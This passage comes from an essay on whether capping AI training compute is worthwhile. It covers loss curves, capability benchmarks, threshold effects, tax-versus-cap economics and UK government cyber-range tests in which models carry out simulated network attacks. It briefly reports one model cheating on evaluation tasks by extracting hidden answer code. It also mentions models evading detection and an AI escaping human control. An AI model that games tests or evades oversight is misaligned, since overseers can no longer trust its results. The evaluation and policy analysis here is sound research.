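He lists four limits of the measure. Developers train on different data and use different test sets, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out advances after pretraining, most notably step-by-step reasoning, which greatly improves what models can do without lowering the loss. And nobody knows how much of the loss on this code is irreducible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a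 model is accurate.

The unknown floor matters most when returns look flat. Pachocki argues that as models approach the floor, progress on loss will appear to slow, but smaller gains will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If the floor is 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44 percent of the loss above the floor. If mistakes fell in proportion, the model could complete tasks almost 80 percent longer. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes only 15 percent of the loss above it, and the model could complete tasks less than 20 percent longer.

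His argument is plausible, but it makes a slowing curve compatible with opposite conclusions. If OpenAI's loss settled at 0.70, its models might be close to the floor, where each further drop of a thousandth would bring a large gain in ability. Or its methods might have stalled far above the floor, with the models barely improving. Only tests of what the models can do would show which is true. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of the floor can't settle this because it applies to ordinary text, not to OpenAI's code.

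The next day, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, a pretrained model that Microsoft had tested on OpenAI's code with OpenAI's permission. He said it was "in the same ballpark" as the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies divide text into tokens the same way, so their losses are directly comparable.

Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that Suleyman told employees in October that Microsoft's pretrained model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. An executive's boast at a staff meeting is weak evidence. But if the claim is even roughly true, the link between compute and loss changes quickly as methods improve, and a curve fitted to last year's training runs will underestimate what the same compute can achieve this year.

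### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

If loss were a good guide to ability, it should have fallen as models became more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Loss then began to fall fast with GPT-5.3 in early 2026.

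Two other measures rose throughout. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into an index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a version of H in human working time. It records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of software tasks, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) collects METR's estimates.

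| Model | OpenAI's loss | Epoch's index | METR's task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 113 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Little different from GPT-4 | 153 | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Near 0.82 | 161 | No firm figure |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the index rose by 27 points and the task length grew about ninetyfold, while the loss hardly moved. The growth came over several models. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, managed tasks of 40 minutes at the end of 2024, and GPT-5 managed three hours in August 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) describes the same pattern across the industry in 2025. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 percent within the year, largely without bigger training runs.

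Loss was a poor guide to the index in 2026 as well. In the seven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the loss fell by roughly 0.09, slightly more than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The index rose 8 points over the same period, or about 13 a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so OpenAI's models improved at about the usual rate, although their loss had begun to fall much faster. Both models' index scores are uncertain by two or three points, which could hide small changes in the rate.

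Anthropic's models may be an exception. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an investigation in which METR had access to the company's unreleased systems. METR estimated that their capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

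### Doubts about the measurements

Some of the apparent flatness in OpenAI's loss may come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

He also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the chart for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, the chart would understate the improvement after GPT-4.

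Such effects can be large. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* reports that Mixtral's tokenizer splits the same text into 13.8 percent more tokens than Llama 3's. Spreading the same total loss over more tokens lowers the average per token by 12 percent, as much as the drop from GPT-4's loss to 0.80. These tokenizers come from different companies, and OpenAI's two may differ much less on code.

METR's task lengths also have problems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 66 of the 170 tasks took people 30 seconds or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper bound on its ability. METR estimated its task length at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. Timothy Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

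GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) found that its estimate depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the unit itself, calling it a flawed premise to rank models by how long tasks take people. A pocket calculator can instantly multiply two ten-digit numbers, which takes a person several minutes, but that doesn't make the calculator a good mathematician.

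These errors are too small to explain the growth from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. They are likely a factor of a few, while the increase was ninetyfold. Epoch's index also rose over the same period, on a wider set of tests. However, the index has no natural unit, so it can show that GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-4 but not whether 27 points is a large difference. Judging that requires working out what the better model is worth.

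All these charts also plot ability against time, but a claim about flat returns is about compute. Three years of flat loss shows flat returns only if developers were using much more compute to pretrain those models, and the chart doesn't show whether they were. Similarly, rising ability doesn't prove that compute caused it. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute.

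### Whether lower loss caused the new abilities

Pachocki presents loss as the main driver of new abilities. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but not the inference he draws from it. Loss and ability have obviously moved together at times, Mowshowitz argues, but much of that may be because everything about the models improves from year to year. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, supports his caution by attributing the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

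OpenAI could separate these causes by giving the same post-training to two pretrained models, one at a loss of 0.91 and one at 0.76, and testing both on the same open problems. If only the second made progress, the lower loss would be a good explanation. OpenAI has not published such an experiment.

The thresholds have weak support because OpenAI matched abilities to losses only in hindsight. Pachocki says it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator could not have used the chart from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 to predict that a loss of 0.76 would bring mathematical discoveries. So the figures give little reason to think that a loss of 0.69 will be harmless, or that it will be dangerous, but they do show that a small fall in loss can come with a large change in ability.

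### From completed tasks to value and harm

The last link can be steep even when the models seem to improve gradually. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", and that many much harder coding problems were suddenly within reach (Willison 2026). This is one user's impression, but he was describing a model whose loss was close to GPT-4's.

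Elsewhere, benchmarks overstate what people get from AI in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that AI agents completed 23 percent of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46 percent in October. METR had already credited GPT-5 with three-hour tasks in August 2025, so real work lagged the benchmark by more than a year. The writer Ramez Naam centres his critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, on this comparison and argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing.

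Even so, OpenAI's figures are far from flat. If mistakes occur at a constant rate per hour of work, the rise in success from 23 to 46 percent means that the length of feasible tasks nearly doubled in seven months. Tasks of four to eight hours give almost the same answer, since success there rose from 13 to 35 percent. That is close to the pace of METR's original chart, in which task length doubled every seven months, as Sinha and colleagues note.

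The agents were also valuable before they were reliable. OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and their median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. These researchers may be unusually enthusiastic because their company makes the agents, but they also know how often the agents fail.

Work that needs judgement has improved less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Returns look steep to someone who wants working code but may look flat to someone who wants a research director.

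Dangerous abilities are measured less thoroughly, and scores are already reaching a ceiling. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting flaws in software. Later models can't score higher, so this curve will stay flat even if they are better at breaking into computers.

### What a mistake about units does to the symmetry objection

Let T be the length of task that a model can complete. The effect of one more unit of compute is then:

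on value: V'(T) × T'(L) × L'(C)

on harm: H'(T) × T'(L) × L'(C)

Someone who sees only that L'(C) is small may overlook a large T'(L). But T'(L) appears in both lines and cancels in their ratio, as K'(C) did in the simplest model, so correcting the mistake raises the estimates of the cap's cost and its safety benefit by the same factor.

Suppose Anna and Boris discover that loss understated the change in ability tenfold. Capping developers at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 now forgoes $440 billion a year, up from $44 billion. Anna's estimate of the harm avoided rises to $176 billion, so she thinks the cap costs the public $264 billion a year on balance, up from $26 billion. Boris's estimate rises to $1,100 billion, so he thinks the public gains $660 billion a year, up from $66 billion. They still disagree about whether the cap is worthwhile, but both now think it costs far more and prevents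 far more harm. Enforcement costs matter less beside these larger sums. If the benchmarks turn out to exaggerate real ability, as Naam believes, all the figures shrink together instead.

Attackers can often try again after failing, which lets them use a model for longer tasks than honest users can, but this doesn't make harmful tasks grow faster than useful ones. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, the formula predicts that a model will complete a 10-step task 99 times in 100 and a task of about 4,600 steps once in 100. A hospital may need the higher success rate, while a patient criminal can use the lower one, so the criminal's feasible task is much longer at any given accuracy. When the error rate falls to a tenth, both tasks become ten times as long. Retries still affect how much harm a model can do, and so the price that Anna or Boris should put on its ability.

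The cancellation fails if value and harm depend on different kinds of task. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, and a computer can check whether a software attack succeeded far more easily than whether a research question was worth asking. If most harm came from work that is easy to check and most benefit from work that is hard to check, T would no longer be a single quantity. Showing that would take evidence about particular dangers, which a general measure such as loss can't provide.

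Without such evidence, someone who argues that a cap would sacrifice little can't consistently say that the public would hardly miss the next model because loss is falling slowly, and also that the model is dangerous because small falls in loss bring new abilities. According to OpenAI, the fall in loss that made its models much better at cyberattacks also let them answer questions that mathematicians had been asking for years.

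## Harm that begins at a threshold

The best-known reply to the symmetry objection is that harm need not grow in step with capability. A threshold effect is a sharp rise in harm or benefit once capability passes some level. For example, someone who can complete only nine of the ten steps in making a dangerous virus can't make it. A model that helps with the tenth step could make the difference, even if it scores only slightly better than its predecessor on every test. A cap on training compute might then prevent a disaster while giving up only a small improvement.

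This reply replaces the simplest model's smooth harm curve with one that has a threshold. Whether that is enough to justify a cap that costs little depends on how much anyone knows about where the threshold is.

### Known and unknown lines

In this invented example, capability stands at 60 on some scale, and each point is worth $5 billion to the public. A catastrophe costing $1 trillion follows if capability passes a threshold, which is unknown but equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100.

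If a cap holds capability at 60 when it would otherwise have reached 62, the chance that the threshold lies between those two levels is 2 in 40, or 5 percent. The cap prevents $50 billion of expected harm and forgoes $10 billion of value. If capability would otherwise have reached 80, the cap averts a 50 percent chance of catastrophe but forgoes ten times as much value.

| Where the line might be | Points prevented | Chance of crossing averted | Expected harm prevented | Forgone value | Ratio |
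|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 100 | 2 | 5% | $50 billion | $10 billion | 5 |
| 60 to 100 | 20 | 50% | $500 billion | $100 billion | 5 |
| 61 to 63 | 2 | 50% | $500 billion | $10 billion | 50 |
| 61 to 63 | 20 | 100% | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | 10 |
| 80 to 82 | 2 | 0% | $0 | $10 billion | 0 |

The first two rows have the same ratio because an unknown cliff is a slope to anyone deciding in advance. If D is the damage beyond the line and f(K) is the probability that the line lies within the next point of capability, then:

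risk reduction ≈ D × f(K) × ΔK

D × f(K) is the H'(K) of the simplest model, and flat returns shrink ΔK, which reduces the harm averted and the value lost alike. The symmetry objection therefore still holds when harm begins at a threshold, as long as nobody knows where the threshold is. The cap may still be a good idea, as it is in this example, but not because returns are flat. If the threshold could be anywhere up to 1,000, preventing 2 points would avert only a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, worth about $2 billion, and the cap would cost more than it saved.

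Evidence that the line lies between 61 and 63 changes the result. Preventing 2 points now averts half of the whole danger, at a tenth of the cost of preventing 20. But the evidence has to place the line just ahead, because if it lies between 80 and 82, a cap that prevents 2 points accomplishes nothing this year. The cap can also be pointless if returns are very flat. A run that would raise capability only from 60 to 60.5 would stay below any line between 61 and 63, so it wouldn't need to be forbidden.

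The reply also requires that benefits don't jump at the same threshold. Suppose a cure worth $1 trillion becomes possible at the same threshold between 61 and 63. The cap that prevents 2 points would then forgo a 50 percent chance of the cure as well as the $10 billion, so it would give up slightly more than it saved. CSET makes this point about small improvements in general, which may "unlock" either valuable or risky capabilities. An advocate of the cap therefore has to name a harm that needs only one more ability, and show that the benefits need more than that ability. For example, a new drug needs clinical trials and factories whatever a model can do, while a model that could break out of its developer's computers might need nothing further to cause harm.

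### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved abruptly. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for even this one simple skill differed about fivefold between the two families of models.

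*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that scoring rules create many of these jumps. A sum with a five-digit answer, for example, counts as right only if every digit is right. Steady gains in accuracy per digit therefore produce a late jump in the score, much as in the project where all ten programs had to work. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's jumps in arithmetic became gradual improvement. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

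A jump in a model's score that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter, because some harms are also all-or-nothing. A thief who opens five of a vault's six locks steals nothing, so the amount stolen jumps even if the thief's skill at each lock improves smoothly. Partial credit provides a warning, since inspectors who count opened locks can see that the thief is getting closer.

Some thresholds remain even when answers get partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes and compared their test results with their pretraining loss. On school mathematics and multiple-choice exams, models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Smoother scoring rules gave the same pattern. The finding supports the existence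 of mild thresholds, at which ability starts to rise instead of leaping to its full height. A forecaster who had seen only the weaker models and concluded that training did nothing for mathematics would still be wrong.

The dispute is now partly about degree. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still discusses whether emergent abilities really exist, and describes two indicators that the makers of BIG-Bench proposed. A task can show some of both linearity, which is how steadily its score improves with scale, and "breakthroughness", which is how far success depends on passing a critical size.

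Choosing where to set a cap depends on predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that researchers are bad at this, and that neither the European Union nor the Biden administration justified its threshold (10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, respectively). She also points out that some harms grow with model size far below those thresholds. For example, larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of the private data they have memorised. Harms like these may not begin at any particular scale.

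### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run an experiment that can be scored both ways. It built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The attacker must explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and extract data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the complete attack would take human experts 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the steps form nine milestones, so a model that fails to finish still gets credit for how far it went.

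AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of an attack and never finished it. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, only about 40 percent more, but it was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

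A difference of only about two percentage points in the success rate at each step may separate these results. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attack, a model would need a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and a 98.4 percent chance to finish 6 in 10.

The real steps are probably not equally hard. On the same assumptions, a model that averaged 16 steps should finish about 2 attempts in 10, and one that averaged 22 should finish 4 or 5. Both models did worse. With so few attempts this could be bad luck, but it would also happen if the last steps were the hardest. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* also notes that the test can't show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skills or because it loses track of a long plan.

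Chance could also explain the difference between 3 and 6 successes, because two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems, provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Last Ones leaves out much of what protects a real company. The attack starts with the intruder already inside the network. No security staff respond, the usual defensive software is missing, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

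### From never to always

AISI then built a harder simulation called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12.

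This is the clearest case of a dangerous ability arriving between one generation of models and the next, but it is weaker evidence that a barely noticeable improvement can bring such an ability. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol's true chance of success was as high as 20 percent and GPT-6 Astra's as low as 80 percent. If the attack consisted of equally hard steps, the error rate per step must still have fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level, however many steps there were. The models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. An improvement that large is hard to call flat returns, and the results don't show how much of it came from extra training compute.

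The same two generations differed less on tests of separate skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on network attacks and 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 and 85 percent. It would have been hard to predict from these scores alone that one model would fail Zero Energy every time and the other would succeed every time. But GPT-6 Astra got the maximum score on both tests, so they may have hidden a large improvement.

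The two models scored almost the same at evading detection, 52 and 51 percent. That matters because Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching the network. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main password protections, and a setup mistake let the models reach internal systems more easily than intended. Irregular found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. For a company with good security staff, the threshold for harm may depend mostly on evasion, the skill that had barely improved.

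Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view. According to Help Net Security, he warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

The symmetry objection depends on the words "some share". An attack on a company's network either succeeds or fails, so each company faces its own threshold. But companies differ in how well they protect themselves, so a slightly better model will break into slightly more of them. Across a whole country, thousands of different thresholds add up to a gradual rise in harm. The threshold reply is stronger for harms that would strike everyone at once, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that permanently escaped human control.

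### Locating the line in advance

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI misjudged when a model would succeed even though it had designed the test network itself and had years of results from earlier models. A government trying to locate a danger in the real world would have less information.

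Developers have trouble telling whether even a finished model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. When OpenAI first assessed Astra, it could say only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level. A written definition specifies the capability to look for, but not how much more training will produce it. Harm also does not necessarily jump at the threshold a company chooses.

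So for most dangers, the first two rows of the table are closer to the truth than the third. Tests with partial credit can still narrow the range for a particular danger. When the best model completed 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, anyone could have inferred from the step count that a full attack was plausibly a generation or two away. An advocate who could show something similar for pandemics or loss of control would have a good case for a cap just below the threshold. AISI's mistake is also a reason to worry that forecasters place such thresholds too far away, although one surprise is weak evidence of a pattern.

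### Caps for jumps and taxes for slopes

A government that wants less of something can cap its quantity or raise its price with a tax. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), assuming that the regulator doesn't know exactly what compliance will cost. A cap then leaves the cost uncertain, while a tax leaves the quantity uncertain. The better choice depends on whether an unexpected cost or an unexpected quantity would do more damage.

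Suppose a regulator expects one more large training run to be worth $3 billion and sets a $4 billion tax to discourage it. The run turns out to be worth $6 billion, so the developer pays the tax and goes ahead. If the run crosses a known threshold, the regulator's mistake causes a catastrophe that a cap would have prevented. If the run only adds $4 billion to a harm that grows smoothly, the tax has worked well, because the run is worth $2 billion more than the harm it does, and a cap would have lost that gain by blocking it.

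When both curves of extra value and extra harm are straight lines, Weitzman's result is:

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about what compute is worth to developers, c is how quickly the value of extra compute falls as they use more, and b is how quickly the harm from extra compute rises. A cap is better than a tax if b is larger than c, and worse if b is smaller. Near a known threshold b is very large, so a cap is better there. Uncertainty about the size of the harm doesn't affect the comparison, provided that it is unrelated to the uncertainty about value.

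felipecalerof applies the same reasoning to AI. The proposal uses hard caps on compute against misalignment and catastrophic misuse, where harm may jump, and a progressive tax just below the cap for broader social harms, which should grow more smoothly. A tax lets the most valuable work continue, but it restrains developers less as they become willing to pay more. It also fails if the developers willing to pay most are the most dangerous. Permits that companies can trade, as they do for carbon emissions, fit AI poorly because a FLOP at a frontier laboratory isn't as harmful as a FLOP at a small start-up.

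Weitzman's rule gives less support to caps when nobody knows where the threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100, each extra point of capability adds the same expected harm. Unless each extra unit of compute adds more capability than the last, b is then at most zero, and the rule favours a tax. In the example, the right tax on a run that adds 2 points would be $50 billion. No developer would pay that for a run worth $10 billion, so the tax would stop it just as a cap would. The choice between them then depends on practical matters. felipecalerof expects caps to be easier to monitor, because inspectors can count physical quantities. felipecalerof also wants to limit how fast capabilities grow so that tests can catch a dangerous ability as it emerges, which doesn't require knowing the threshold beforehand.

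### Cooperation when the threshold is uncertain

Governments also need to agree on a cap, and an unknown threshold makes that harder. Suppose ten states would each bear a tenth of the $1 trillion catastrophe, and one of them could gain $10 billion for itself by going from 60 to 62. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100, that state has a 5 percent chance of losing $100 billion, which is an expected loss of $5 billion. It goes ahead, although the expected loss to all ten states is $50 billion. If it knows that the threshold is between 61 and 63, the chance rises to 50 percent and its own expected loss to $50 billion, so it holds back without a treaty, as long as it trusts the others to do the same.

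Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this kind of problem with volunteers in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten could pay into a common fund, and if the fund fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. When the players knew the threshold, most groups raised enough. When they knew only the range it fell in, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference.

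In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same researchers varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide, and the change between the two was fairly sharp. Research that reduces uncertainty about a danger might therefore do little to increase cooperation until the remaining range is quite small.

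Climate experiments are an imperfect guide to AI. Payments into a fund add up, so one generous player can make up for a mean one, but restraint by nine states can't make up for a tenth that trains a dangerous system. The players also had no inspectors and no way to enforce a promise, and a compute treaty would try to provide both. A ceiling such as 10^24 FLOP would give inspectors a definite number to check. But governments would lack the certainty about where the danger begins that helped Barrett and Dannenberg's players, because everyone would know that negotiators had chosen the number and that the danger might begin at a different one.

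## Dangerous abilities that do not track general ability

The threshold reply measures capability on a single scale, but another reply to the symmetry objection treats general ability and dangerous skills separately. A model's usefulness may depend on its general ability, while the danger it poses depends on a particular skill, such as breaking into computers. If extra training compute greatly improves the dangerous skill but barely improves general ability, a cap could prevent a lot of harm while giving up little value.

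### A test with two abilities

Let G stand for general ability, which determines value, and X for a dangerous ability, which determines harm. The ratio of risk reduction to forgone value is then:

(H'(X) ÷ V'(G)) × (X'(C) ÷ G'(C))

The ratio X'(C) ÷ G'(C) compares how much dangerous ability X and general ability G change for the same increase in compute C. On a single scale, X and G are the same thing, so the ratio equals 1 and has no effect. With two scales, it can determine whether a cap is worthwhile.

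Anna, the minister who thinks harm grows only 0.4 times as fast as value, can apply this test to a cap that limits developers to 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. The table shows what happens if either ability responds to compute more or less strongly than she assumed.

| Useful ability responds | Dangerous ability responds | Forgone value | Harm avoided | Net gain to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
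| As Anna assumed | As Anna assumed | $44 billion | $17.6 billion | −$26.4 billion |
| A tenth as much | A tenth as much | $4.4 billion | $1.8 billion | −$2.6 billion |
| A tenth as much | As Anna assumed | $4.4 billion | $17.6 billion | $13.2 billion |
| As Anna assumed | Three times as much | $44 billion | $52.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| As Anna assumed | Not at all | $44 billion | $0 | −$44 billion |

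If both abilities respond to compute a tenth as strongly, Anna still opposes the cap, as the symmetry objection predicts. If only the useful ability responds that weakly, she should support the cap, because it then costs little and still reduces the danger. But if the dangerous ability comes from something the cap doesn't limit, the public gives up $44 billion without gaining any safety.

Evidence for X'(C) is hard to find, because most published measurements show how abilities have changed over time:

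yearly rise in X ≈ X'(C) × yearly rise in C + the effect of everything else

"Everything else" includes better data, better training methods and more inference compute, so a dangerous ability could double every few months even if X'(C) were zero. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that people outside the frontier companies have a poor understanding of how each of these inputs produces new capabilities. So for each danger, it matters which input researchers varied.

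### Hacking compared with ordinary programming

AISI has tracked hacking ability with a set of self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then estimated the length of task that each model completes 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

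In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The steady rise of 14 points a year in Epoch AI's general index doesn't show that hacking has outpaced other abilities, because index points and doublings are different units. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the index rose 27 points while METR's task length grew ninetyfold, which is about six and a half doublings, or one for every 4 points. At that rate, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every three and a half months, which is faster than AISI's 4.7 months for hacking.

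AISI also calculated from METR's results that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, again at 80 percent reliability. Programming, which accounts for much of what companies pay AI developers for, had therefore improved slightly faster than hacking. Fist and colleagues give doubling times of 7 months for software and 5 for cybersecurity, which suggests the opposite. The results probably differ because the 7-month figure comes from METR's original chart, which went back to 2019, whereas AISI's trend starts in late 2024.

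It is harder to tell whether hacking has pulled ahead since February 2026. AISI's suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI couldn't estimate the longest task the model could complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

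That is the best evidence that progress in hacking ability has sped up. It supports a cap only if the same models were not as far ahead in useful work. Mythos Preview was ahead in useful work too, since including it shortens AISI's estimate for software from 4.2 months to 4 months.

### The inputs behind better hacking

OpenAI's loss figures suggest that pretraining contributed little to the first part of this rise. Mowshowitz reads them as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He also notes that GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025. If he is right, GPT-5.5 beat AISI's trend with a pretrained model that predicted text about as well as one from a year earlier.

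Training compute includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so the loss figures alone can't show what a cap would have prevented. A cap might have stopped some of the reinforcement learning that made models better at hacking, but companies don't publish enough about how they divide their compute for outsiders to say how much.

Inference compute clearly affected performance. AISI limits each attempt in its suite to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated company networks, and expects that even more would help. OpenAI found that all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, got better at exploiting software flaws when they reasoned for longer.

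Spending on inference may also explain part of the apparent leap in AI models' ability to find software flaws. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above its 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. In curl, a heavily audited program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

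The best evidence on the other side is the leap in hacking ability that OpenAI links to losses below 0.8. But OpenAI links the leap in mathematics to the same range. If lower loss caused both, the ratio X'(C) ÷ G'(C) may not have changed much.

### Persuasion

Researchers have come closer to separating the inputs in studies of political persuasion, a skill that could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues first tested single messages, in *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2024). They showed almost 26,000 people messages from 24 models of very different sizes. The best models at the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did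 almost perfectly.

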